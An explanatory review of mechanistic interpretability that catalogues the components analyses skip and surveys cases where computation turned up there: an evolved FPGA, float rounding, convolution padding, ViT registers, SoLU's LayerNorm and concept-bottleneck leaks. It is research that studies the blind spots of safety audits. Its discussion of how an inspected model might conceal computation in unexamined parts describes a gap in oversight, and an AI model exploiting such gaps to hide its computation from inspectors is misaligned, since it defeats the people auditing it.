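# Hidden computation in the components that interpretability analyses skip

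## What do interpretability analyses leave out of a model?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal computations, rather than from its inputs and outputs alone. Most of this work concerns language models, which continue a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built from a few repeating parts. Researchers have studied two of these parts in depth: attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. They also study features, which are directions in the network's internal vectors that each represent one property of the input.

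A working system contains more than the parts an interpretability analysis studies. Tables turn tokens into vectors, a rescaling step precedes almost every operation, and a random draw often picks the next token. A deployed product may add a search index, a set of tools and several pages of instructions. A side component is any part of the system that an analysis holds constant, treats as given or ignores, so the side components vary between analyses. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied small transformers without MLP layers, partly because they had made little progress in understanding those layers. MLP layers have since become a main object of study.

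A safety team might search a model's attention heads and MLP layers for the mechanism behind a dangerous behavior, find nothing, and conclude that the model is safe, even though the behavior could come from a component the team did not examine.

### One token's path through a transformer

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The expected next token is "Mary". The last token of the prompt, "to", passes through every kind of component in the model.

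The model begins by looking up the row for "to" in a learned table, the embedding. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for the token's position $n$:

$$x^0_n = W_E[t_n] + p_n$$

This sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, and both add their output to the stream without overwriting what is there:

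$$x^l_n = x^{l-1}_n + a^l_n + m^l_n$$

The final vector is therefore the embedding plus what each layer adds. Much of interpretability relies on this, because a sum can be separated into its terms.

Before a layer uses the stream, it normalizes a copy of it. In LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, the formula is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. RMSNorm, common in newer models, leaves out the subtraction of the mean.

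An attention head then does two separate jobs. It works out where to look by comparing a query vector $q$ from the current position with a key vector $k$ from each position up to and including it. The result is the attention pattern, a set of positive weights that sum to one:

$$A_{n,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(q_n \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head's other job is to move information, the values, in those proportions. With $\hat{x}$ for the normalized stream vector, the head's output is

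$$h_n = \sum_{j \le n} A_{n,j}\, W_O W_V\, \hat{x}_j$$

The heads that Wang and colleagues call name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary" and copy the name to the end of the sentence.

The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the normalized vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $\phi$ to each entry and multiplies by a second matrix. The vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ are biases, constants that do not depend on the input:

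$$m_n = W_2\, \phi(W_1 \hat{x}_n + b_1) + b_2$$

After the last layer $L$, the model normalizes once more, and the unembedding matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\ell = W_U\, \mathrm{LN}(x^L_n)$$

GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The average gap was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

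A sampler finishes the job. It converts the logits into probabilities and draws a token, or simply takes the most probable one:

$$P(v) = e^{\ell_v} / \sum_u e^{\ell_u}, \qquad t_{n+1} \sim P$$

In the same test, the network gave the correct name an average probability of 49%. A sampler that draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities would pick a different token about half the time, even though the network almost always gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

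### The standard methods and where they look

The crudest method is ablation, which means removing a part's output and seeing what changes. Wang and colleagues found that setting an output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts rely on its average value. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar.

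Patching is more selective. The analyst runs the model on one input but transplants some activations from another run. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of a set of parts $S$ as

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{S \leftarrow \tilde{h}}))$$

where $M$ scores the output and $\tilde{h}$ is the transplanted activation. Nothing in the formula restricts $S$ to heads and MLP layers. An analyst could patch an embedding or a normalization denominator, though few do.

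By repeating such tests, researchers assemble a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and connections that accounts for one behavior. The circuit for the Mary-and-John task contains 26 attention heads and covers 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on normalization or the embedding matrices, and they left MLP layers out of the main experiments. In a preliminary check, removing any one MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. So the 26 heads depend on MLP layers that are not in the circuit.

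Other methods look for features inside the vectors. A sparse autoencoder learns to write an activation vector $h$ as a combination $Dz$, where $D$ is a large dictionary of directions and only a few entries of $z$ are nonzero. It describes what is present at one point in the network, but not how it got there. Transcoders, as in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), cover a step of computation by learning to predict an MLP layer's output from its input through a few active features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) linked transcoder features across layers into attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

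In everyday use, these methods cover the residual stream, the MLP layers and what attention heads write. They cover the attention pattern inconsistently. Wang and colleagues traced which earlier heads make the name movers attend to "Mary", but *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) still calls attention patterns an "often-overlooked component". Embeddings, normalization and sampling usually receive little analysis.

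### Frozen, taken as input, or outside the file

Some omissions come from freezing, which replaces a quantity that depends on the input with its recorded value. Elhage and colleagues describe freezing attention as a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every attention pattern, then runs again with those patterns fixed. In their attention-only models, this makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the normalization denominators, and Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, apply the same method to an image generator.

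Freezing the attention patterns is convenient because the resulting linear function splits exactly into a sum, so each earlier part of the model has a definite share of the result. But with the patterns fixed, the analysis can explain only what information a head moved, not why it attended to those positions.

Most of normalization is harmless to leave out. Subtracting the mean, scaling by $\gamma$ and adding $\beta$ are fixed operations, and Elhage and colleagues show how to merge them into the neighboring weight matrices. Only the division by $\sigma$ can't be merged this way. Many papers don't discuss normalization further. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes out the residual stream "with normalization absorbed", *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) omits the step because it is not the survey's focus, and Barez and colleagues leave it out of their notation for simplicity.

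Freezing the division can hide how removing one part of a model changes another part's contribution. Suppose a stream vector has two entries, (3, 4), where one part of the model wrote the 3 and another wrote the 4. Dividing by the vector's length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). If the 4 is deleted, the real model divides (3, 0) by 3 and gets (1, 0), so the first part's contribution grows by two thirds even though it still wrote 3. With the denominator frozen at 5, the calculation still gives 0.6. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that once an intervention substantially changes the denominators, the ones recorded in an attribution graph no longer describe the model.

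Analyses also leave out parts of the model that they treat as inputs. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, token embeddings and error nodes have arrows leading out but none leading in. Error nodes contain whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Treating embeddings as inputs seems reasonable, since a trace has to start somewhere. The row for "Mary" is the same in every sentence, so it involves no computation on the particular prompt. But the row still contains information learned in training. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers, just an embedding followed by an unembedding, can still learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". The issue is larger for n-gram lookup tables, a newer component in which the last few tokens together determine which row is used. Such a row already depends on several words before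 any head has combined them.

Analyses often leave out positions and biases as well. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) omits position embeddings, along with normalization, because they "will not affect our discussion". Elhage and colleagues set positions aside because models handle them in several competing ways, which would complicate the equations. They also drop biases, since a model can reproduce them with ordinary weights and an extra dimension that always equals one. *Failure by Interference* (2025) omits a bias term for simplicity. Mazur and colleagues combine biases and other constant terms into a single number for each feature they explain, and exclude that number from the graph. Leaving out constants is reasonable when explaining a difference between two prompts, since a constant cannot by itself account for one. But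 a constant can make a model lean toward the same answer on every prompt, which an auditor might well want to know.

The remaining omissions are outside the model file. Attribution graphs end at the logits, so they leave out the sampler. They also leave out the scaffold, which is the prompts, code, memory and tools that turn a model into a working system. The graphs do include a prompt's text, as embeddings, but not the reason it is there. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, list what an agent adds to its language model: persistent memory, often in a searchable database, external tools, and the code that coordinates several agents. They argue that current interpretability techniques, which researchers developed mainly for static models, have trouble with such systems.

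*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trained simple classifiers on sparse-autoencoder features from two open models. Before any external action took place, the classifiers could predict whether a step needed a tool and how risky the call would be, but they don't cover what the tool then returns. Analysts understandably stop at this point, because a weight file is the same on every machine, while a retrieval store (a collection of texts or vectors that the system searches as it runs) can change with every new document, and a tool may belong to another company. Even inside the file, most circuit methods explain the choice of one specific token and struggle with behavior that unfolds over many, as Barez and colleagues note.

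### Mattering, migration and concealment

Three claims about the components that interpretability analyses skip each need separate evidence: that such a component matters, that computation has moved into it, and that something is deliberately hidden there. People who worry about these components tend to conflate the three claims.

To show that a part matters, an experimenter has to change it and watch the model's behavior. Barez and colleagues call a part necessary if removing it degrades the behavior, and sufficient if it reproduces the behavior while everything else runs on activations from a corrupted input. Ablating parts one at a time can understate their importance. For example, each MLP layer in GPT-2 small looks dispensable when ablated alone, although the model needs them as a group.

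Ablations can also overstate a component's importance. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, took the standard deviation that GPT-2's normalization steps divide by and replaced it with a fixed average. Replacing it everywhere at once damaged the model beyond repair. Replacing it one step at a time, with a little further training in between, raised the largest GPT-2 model's cross-entropy loss, a measure of prediction error, by only about 0.03. The division looks essential when ablated, yet the model can be retrained to do nearly as well without it. The ablation is better evidence of how much the original model relied on the division, and the retraining is better evidence of whether language modeling requires it.

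Migration occurs when training or a change of design moves a piece of work from one part of a system to another. Evidence for it has to compare two systems, or one system at two times. The same measurement should show the work growing in one part and shrinking in another, and the comparison should include a control that went through everything except the suspected cause. Baroni and colleagues had such a control, a set of models that received the same amount of extra training but kept their normalization. Their experiment may also contain a small migration. During the extra training, the model learned, under a penalty, to keep its vectors at a similar scale across positions, so the other layers arguably took over some of the work of normalization's division.

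When Wang and colleagues disabled the name mover heads, other heads that normally do not move the name began to do so. No weights had changed, so the model already contained this backup, and the ablation revealed it. A component that takes over after an ablation is therefore not evidence of migration.

A claim that a model conceals computation needs the most evidence, since it is a claim about why the computation sits where it does. An explanation's omission of a component is very weak evidence of concealment, because analysts skip components for convenience and training puts computation wherever that lowers the loss. A record showing that a developer intended to hide the computation would be good evidence. So would a pair of training runs that differ only in whether the trainer penalized what inspectors could see in the examined components, if the computation appeared in the skipped component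 only under the penalty. But this second result would show only that inspection pushed the computation out of view. To show that the model itself had planned this, an experimenter would also need to find that the model represents the inspection internally and that altering this representation changes where the computation goes.

| Part | Who usually skips it | What skipping assumes |
|---|---|---|
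| Attention pattern | Ameisen and colleagues and Mazur and colleagues freeze it | Why a head looks where it does is not the crux of the behavior |
| Normalization denominator | The same two groups freeze it; Barez and colleagues omit it from their notation | The scale barely moves when something upstream changes |
| Token embeddings | Attribution graphs start from them | The table supplies raw material and does no work of its own |
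| N-gram lookup tables | Any analysis that starts from the looked-up vector | Combining several tokens in a table needs no explanation |
| Positions | *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*; Elhage and colleagues | Word order affects the behavior in no special way |
| Bias terms | *Failure by Interference*; Mazur and colleagues | Only differences between inputs need explaining |
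| MLP layers | Wang and colleagues, in their main experiments | The heads carry the part of the task that matters |
| Reconstruction errors | Ameisen and colleagues give them no incoming arrows | What the transcoder missed resembles what it caught, or is small |
| Sampler | Graphs and circuits that end at the logits | The highest-scoring token is the behavior |
| Retrieval stores, tools, prompts and memory | Most methods designed for a single static model | The system behaves as its weights do |

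## When has computation turned up in a part nobody was examining?

An analyst who skips a component assumes that it does no computation of its own. People have been wrong about this in evolved hardware, image models and language models, usually without realizing they had made the assumption. Inspection didn't influence the optimization in any of the cases below, so none of them involved concealment.

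### Cells with no wire to the output

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to design an electronic circuit. The algorithm began with fifty random designs, scored each one, and bred the next fifty from the better ones, adding a few random mutations. The designs ran on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small identical cells. Bits in the chip's memory set which logic function each cell performs and which of its four neighbors supply its inputs.

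*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit evolved to hold its output at one steady voltage for a 1 kHz square wave and at another for a 10 kHz one. A clock would have made this easy, but the circuit had none. It was confined to a 10 by 10 corner of the chip, where each cell passes a signal on in a few nanoseconds, and the periods it had to tell apart were about five orders of magnitude longer. Designs were scored only on their output voltage. After about 4,100 generations, the best one worked without visible error.

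Thompson traced every path to the circuit's output and found that only about half of the cells lay on one. To test which cells mattered, Thompson ran a program that repeatedly picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, measured the circuit again, and kept the clamp if performance did not drop. This left 32 cells unclamped. Some of them were on no path to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit perform worse. Thompson guessed that they affected their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

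Some unconnected cells affected the circuit more than others. Clamping one of those in the top-left corner only added stray pulses or a short delay, but clamping the one at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit. Two live signals also pass through that cell on their way elsewhere. The unconnected cells seem to affect the circuit through timing, since they lie on or beside the routes of signals whose delays are critical. Much further probing did not explain how the circuit measures the length of a wave. Neither a digital simulation of the same wiring nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the behavior.

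The search nearly missed some cells in the top-left corner. Clamping any one of them changed the score by less than the measurement noise, but clamping all of them did noticeable damage. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a stretch to catch the stray spikes. The combined effect of the MLP layers in GPT-2 small is also easy to miss when they are tested one at a time.

The design also depended on temperature and on its position on the chip, which no one could have predicted from the logic diagram. It had evolved within a 10-degree temperature range, and outside that range its output began to flicker. When Thompson copied the best design to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although a hundred more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

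### Rounding errors as an activation function

Without a nonlinear function between its matrix multiplications, a neural network gains nothing from extra layers, because the matrices collapse into one:

$$W_3(W_2(W_1 x)) = (W_3 W_2 W_1)\,x$$

This is a theorem about real numbers, and computers use approximations to them. In the common 32-bit format the smallest ordinary positive number is $m = 2^{-126}$, about $10^{-38}$. The format can express still smaller numbers in a special form, but TensorFlow, a popular software library, had switched that form off for everything except matrix multiplication. Its other operations therefore ended with an unadvertised extra step:

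$$r(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } |z| \ge m \\ 0 & \text{if } |z| < m \end{cases}$$

This step breaks the distributive law. Let $a = 0.4m$, $b = 0.5m$ and $c = 1/m$. Adding first gives $0.9m$, which becomes zero, so $(a+b)c = 0$. Multiplying first gives $ac + bc = 0.9$.

OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) reports an attempt to put this to use. The network had three purely linear layers and was built to recognize handwritten digits. Its code divided the first layer's output by $2^{125}$ and scaled the result up again at the end. At that scale, any value between −0.5 and 0.5 falls below the cutoff and becomes exactly zero, while every other value passes through unchanged, so the operation can serve as an activation function.

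Backpropagation, the standard training method, couldn't exploit the rounding because it finds the direction of improvement by differentiating the network's formulas, which don't include the rounding. OpenAI instead used evolution strategies, a method that perturbs the weights at random, runs the actual network and moves the weights toward the perturbations that scored better. The resulting network reached 96.7% test accuracy and above 99% training accuracy, compared with 92% and 94% for a linear network that OpenAI trained with backpropagation.

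The comparison changes the training method and the use of rounding together, and OpenAI gives no result for evolution strategies at an ordinary scale. Still, a truly linear classifier would struggle to fit over 99% of those images, so the rounding very probably made the network nonlinear. The experiment doesn't show that this happens by accident, because hidden values in a normal network are nowhere near $10^{-38}$ and the researchers had to put them in that range.

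### Position from a border of zeros

Convolutional networks, the standard image models of the 2010s, slide small filters across an image and apply the same weights everywhere. In principle, a filter's output depends on the part of the image it covers, not on its position. At the border, the filter extends past the edge, so designers surround the image with zeros. They treated this zero padding as just a way to keep a layer's output the same size as its input.

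A one-dimensional example shows how zero padding can reveal position. Suppose a filter adds each pixel to its two neighbors, and the input is a row of five identical pixels, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). With a zero added at each end, the output is (2, 3, 3, 3, 2). A second pass, padded the same way, gives (5, 8, 9, 8, 5). You can now tell each pixel's distance from the nearest edge by its value, even though the pixels started out identical. An asymmetric filter would also distinguish left from right.

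Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested for this in real networks. They had noticed that a model that marks the most eye-catching region of a photograph marked a different region when they cropped the photograph slightly, though the objects hadn't changed. So they took networks that others had trained to name objects, froze the weights, and trained one small layer to predict from the internal features a map that was the same for every image, such as a ramp from dark at the left to bright at the right.

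When a small layer predicted the ramp from the features of a network called VGG16, the rank correlation between the predicted and true ramps was 0.742, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.933 with features from the deeper ResNet-152, and 0.012 when the layer worked directly from the pixels. On an entirely black image, which contains no visual clue to position, the correlation was 0.751 for VGG16 and 0.987 for ResNet-152.

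Removing the padding from VGG16 cut its score to 0.381, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The network had learned its weights with padding in place, so removing it also disturbed every later layer. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) ran a fairer comparison in *Position, Padding and Predictions*. They trained a small five-layer network separately with each kind of padding, then measured how well a readout could recover the ramp and a second map, a bright bump in the center.

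| Padding during training | Correlation, ramp | Correlation, central bump |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.406 | 0.591 |
| Zeros, with outputs at the edge scaled up to compensate | 0.424 | 0.604 |
| Pixels from the opposite edge | 0.296 | 0.455 |
| Copies of the edge pixels | 0.218 | 0.396 |
| Mirror image of the edge | 0.212 | 0.409 |
| None | 0.204 | 0.429 |

Padding with zeros roughly doubles the ramp score. Padding with copied or mirrored pixels adds almost nothing, presumably because it gives a filter no abrupt change to respond to. Islam and colleagues write in their abstract that a lack of padding "precludes" position encoding. That claim is too strong, since the bottom row still shows some position information.

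A readout can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. The 2020 evidence that it does has a flaw. Islam and colleagues trained VGG16 from scratch to label every pixel of an image, and it scored 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without on the usual measure of overlap. But removing padding also makes the network's internal maps smaller and coarser. In the 2021 experiments, on a similar task, a network with zero padding scored 64.1% and one without scored 9.2%. Stretching the unpadded network's maps back to full size raised its score to 61.9%. Nearly all of the 2021 drop therefore came from lost resolution, and some of the 2020 drop may have too.

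The cleaner demonstration involves the background color, which researchers usually choose without much thought. Islam and colleagues pasted small photographs at random places on a large plain canvas and trained networks to classify them, this time keeping the resolution equal. On the largest white canvas, accuracy was 79.7% with padding and 24.9% without. On a black canvas, the figures were 81.7% and 78.8%. Black pixels are zeros, so a black canvas can stand in for the missing padding.

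### Background patches in vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. They also add a class token, whose final vector summarizes the image. These models learn from labeled, captioned or unlabeled images, and none of the training objectives gives a special role to a patch of empty sky, so an analyst would expect that patch's vector to describe sky.

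The problem first showed up when LOST, a method that locates objects using a model's internal maps, worked well with a model called DINO but poorly with its stronger successor, DINOv2. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps, often over uniform background. The vectors at those spots were about ten times as long as the rest. These outliers made up 2.37% of patches in the largest DINOv2 model, where they emerged around layer 15 of 40 and only after a third of training.

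Darcet and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on single patch vectors to see what each contained. The classifiers identified a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time for ordinary patches and 22.8% for outliers. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's own pixels, but they were better for classifying the whole image. Classifiers identified an aircraft model 79.1% of the time from one outlier, compared with 17.1% from one ordinary patch and 87.3% from the class token. The gap between outliers and ordinary patches was much smaller on ImageNet, a broad set of everyday categories, where outliers scored 69.0% and ordinary patches 65.8%. The researchers interpret these results as evidence that large models learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse them to store, process and retrieve global information.

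If models need such a place, a designer can supply one. Darcet and colleagues added a few blank tokens, called registers, and discarded them at the output. The outliers disappeared in models trained with registers. LOST's success rate with DINOv2 on one standard dataset rose from 35.3% to 55.4%, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. The computation seems to have migrated because the design changed, and the comparison has the right control, a model with the same training and no registers.

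Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers to a small set of neurons. In one OpenCLIP model, fewer than ten neurons in the MLP layer where the outliers first appear had consistently high activations at the outlier patches. By editing such neurons, the team could move the outliers to any patch, while the same edit on random neurons had little effect. The model needs the outliers, but their position matters little. Setting the neurons to zero cut its accuracy by about 20%, whereas moving their activity to an extra, untrained token left accuracy unchanged at 71.3%.

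It is less clear why the model needs them. They may serve as memory, or they may act as a bias on attention, a nearly constant contribution that lets a head do little when there is no useful information to move. Jiang and colleagues found that five extra tokens had almost the same effect on the final attention layer as one (similarity 0.985). A single artificial token that they assembled from four trained registers reproduced much of the four's combined effect (similarity 0.834). These results favor the bias account, since four separate memories shouldn't compress so easily. However, classifiers show that the extra token also carries information about the image's class. The ablation shows that the model needs the activity, but none of the papers in this exchange shows that the model later uses the class information.

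Later work has qualified the original claims. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed that outliers in the largest DINOv2 model tend to occur in redundant patches. They also found outliers in small models, although Darcet and colleagues had proposed that outliers appear only in large ones. Bright spots in attention maps don't always correspond to long vectors. The large DINOv2 model, one size below the biggest, had a prominent spot with no matching outlier in its output. The choice of layer may partly explain this, since Jiang and colleagues saw the longest vectors in that model shrink in the last layer.

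Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) seem to offer a sharper challenge in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*. They trained sparse autoencoders on register tokens and on high-norm outlier patches, then deleted the five most active features. Deleting register features changed the model's final representation by 48.17%, and deleting outlier features changed it by 0.31%. But they used the small version of DINOv2, in which Darcet and colleagues had seen no outliers, and counted the longest 2.37% of patch vectors as outliers, so these may have been ordinary patches. And deleting the five least active register features did nearly as much damage, 47.05%, so the damage didn't depend on what the particular features meant. The autoencoder's imperfect copy of the register vectors may have been enough to cause it.

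### The LayerNorm that undid SoLU's bargain

Unlike the systems so far, which were designed without interpretability in mind, *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) describes language models designed specifically so that people could read their MLP neurons. A neuron here is one entry of the vector inside an MLP layer. In ordinary models, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by spreading features across many of them.

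Their remedy was a new activation function, SoLU:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

SoLU multiplies each activation by its softmax weight, and softmax gives most of the weight to the largest entries. A feature that occupies a single neuron therefore keeps most of its size, while a feature that several neurons share shrinks. For example, SoLU turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.79, 0, 0, 0) but (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). Training should then favor one feature per neuron.

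On its own, SoLU made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the gap was larger for bigger models. The team then added an extra LayerNorm right after SoLU, hoping to fix the scale of the activations and help training. With this change, models from 1 to 64 layers performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

The gain in readability also seemed to persist. For each of five model sizes, Elhage and colleagues drew 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one. Evaluators, who didn't know which model a neuron came from, spent a minute or two reading passages that activated it strongly. They marked the neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, they marked about 35% of the ordinary models' neurons interpretable, compared with about 60%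 of the SoLU models' neurons. At 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of only about one standard error with 60 neurons in each group. In a 16-layer model, adding the extra LayerNorm without SoLU gave roughly half of the improvement.

The trouble is in the algebra. Write $Z = \sum_i e^{x_i}$ for the denominator of the softmax. It is a single positive number for the whole vector, so it comes out as a factor:

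$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\left(x \odot e^{x}\right)$$

Multiplying a vector by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its mean and standard deviation by $\alpha$ as well, so LayerNorm cancels the factor:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\alpha v) = \frac{\alpha v - \alpha\mu}{\alpha\sigma} = \mathrm{LN}(v)$$

The learned scale and shift come afterward and change nothing in the argument. With $\alpha = 1/Z$,

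$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x \odot e^{x})$$

The denominator, which made large entries shrink the whole vector, has no effect downstream. It changes only the activations the evaluators examined, which the team took from before the extra LayerNorm.

After SoLU, the concentrated vector above has length 3.79 and the spread one has length 0.52, about a seventh as long. LayerNorm turns them into (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which both have length 2, so the spread feature is back at full strength. It stays small only when it shares the vector with a concentrated feature. For (4, 1, 1, 0), the output is about (1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60), in which the two middle entries barely differ from the last. This fits Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis of two tiers of features, in which features that align with a neuron dominate when present and the others come through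 when no aligned feature is present.

The algebra proves that the extra LayerNorm can restore spread features, but not that trained models rely on this. To test whether they do, the team compared passages that activated a neuron to different degrees, before and after the LayerNorm, and had the strong impression that unrelated passages were more common after it. One author then sorted about a thousand passages for a single neuron, which responds to "left" and "right", especially in phrases about parts of the body. After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to have nothing to do with either word. The author knew whether each passage came from before or after the LayerNorm, and the team calls the check informal, though they thought the effect too striking to be an artifact.

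This evidence is weak because it rests on one neuron and one unblinded judge. The recovered performance is further evidence, but the LayerNorm might also have helped for the reason the team first had in mind. A direct test would set the weak activations to zero before the LayerNorm and measure how much worse the model predicts text. If the loss rose back toward that of the original SoLU models, the hidden features would account for the difference.

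The readability score couldn't have detected this, because evaluators saw only strong activations and the restored features are in weak ones. In a later note, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had become more pessimistic about the measure. A neuron can have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly, so an architecture that makes strong activations clearer will raise the score even if the weak ones still have several meanings. They still thought SoLU worthwhile because it let them understand many neurons they hadn't been able to interpret before, especially in the first MLP layer. But they warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations might wrongly believe they had seen every feature.

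### Leaks through concept scores

A concept bottleneck model makes its explanation a required step in the prediction. One part scores the input on human-named concepts, such as "red wings" or "hooked beak". Another part predicts the label from those scores alone, so in principle nothing else can influence the answer. However, the scores are often soft, meaning they can take any value between 0 and 1. A person who reads "red wings: 0.90" takes it as a yes and ignores the exact value.

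Training can favor hiding extra information in the concept scores. Suppose two bird species both have red wings, and a model's only concept is "red wings". With yes-or-no scores, the species look identical, so the label predictor can only guess, at a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the concept part instead outputs 0.90 for one species and 0.99 for the other, both scores still count as correct, and the average concept loss rises from zero to just 0.06. A label predictor that subtracts 0.945 from the score and multiplies by 100 gets odds of about 90 to 1 in favor of the right species, which reduces the label loss to 0.01. If training minimizes the sum of the two losses, it favors leaking the species through the score, because that lowers the total from 0.69 to 0.07.

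Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label predictor stops this leak. The model then goes back to guessing between the two species, which shows that the list of concepts is too short for the task. Rounding can still fail when there are many concepts, because joint training can flip an unimportant one to signal the label. Designers can remove that incentive by training the concept part first, without access to labels. Even then, a soft score may vary with something else in the image, such as how bright the red is, and the label predictor can use that variation.

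Another repair is to add an explicitly unnamed channel for whatever the named concepts miss. The analyst can then no longer claim that the concepts explain everything, but can measure the part they don't. If a model already has a leak, comparing its accuracy with soft and with rounded concept scores gives a rough estimate of the leak's size. The same reasoning applies to a language model with a layer of named concepts if later layers receive graded activations and the reader sees only the names.

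### How far the cases generalize

In most of these cases, people believed a part was inert because they relied on an idealized description of the system, such as a wiring diagram, the algebra of real numbers or the rule that a filter works the same everywhere. Thompson's algorithm scored voltages on a real chip, and evolution strategies scored a network with its rounding included, so both could use any effect that reached the output, even one the description left out. Backpropagation is more restricted because it can't use effects that its formulas omit. But those formulas include padding, background patches and an extra LayerNorm, and the people studying those models had attached no importance to them.

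The cases are also a biased sample, because researchers publish when a part turns out to compute something unexpected, but seldom when they confirm that a part does nothing. Some of the conditions were also unusual. Thompson left out the clock that keeps digital circuits predictable, and OpenAI moved a network's activations to the edge of what the number format can represent. We can conclude from these cases that hidden computation happens, but not how often.

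A few of the studies do indicate how common inert parts were. Thompson's search covered the whole array, and 68 of its 100 cells could stay clamped without affecting the circuit. In the largest DINOv2 model, nearly 98% of patches were not outliers. Padding with mirrored pixels left hardly more trace of position than no padding. In these systems, most of what looked inert was inert, and the exceptions were few but sometimes essential. To get a comparable figure for a language model, someone would have to list the skipped components in advance and test every one, including those nobody suspects.

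## How much of a task can the embeddings carry?

An attribution graph starts from the token embeddings without explaining them, yet the embedding table is one of the largest parts of a small model. GPT-2 small's token table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, or 38.6 million in total. That is about 31% of the model's 124 million parameters, and the model reuses the table as its unembedding. The share falls as models get wider, because the table grows in proportion to the width while the matrices inside the layers grow with its square. In GPT-2 XL, which has a width of 1,600, the table holds about 5% of the roughly 1.5 billion parameters.

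Parameter counts measure storage rather than computation, though. For each token, GPT-2 copies one row from its embedding table but multiplies by every attention and MLP weight. The important question is how much of a task training can store in those rows in advance, and how much the model must still compute for each prompt.

### Clock arithmetic

Addition modulo 12 works like a clock face. 9 + 5 = 2, because the count starts again after 12. To a network, "9" and "5" are arbitrary symbols, but suppose the embedding places each number $a$ on a circle, 30 degrees per step:

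$$E_a = (\cos\theta_a, \sin\theta_a), \qquad \theta_a = 2\pi a/12$$

Two identities from school trigonometry then give the sum:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$
$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

The table holds (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5. The products combine to (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60 degrees, which represents 2. If the unembedding stores the same circle, the score for a candidate answer $c$ is $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$, which is 1 for the right answer and at most 0.87 for any other.

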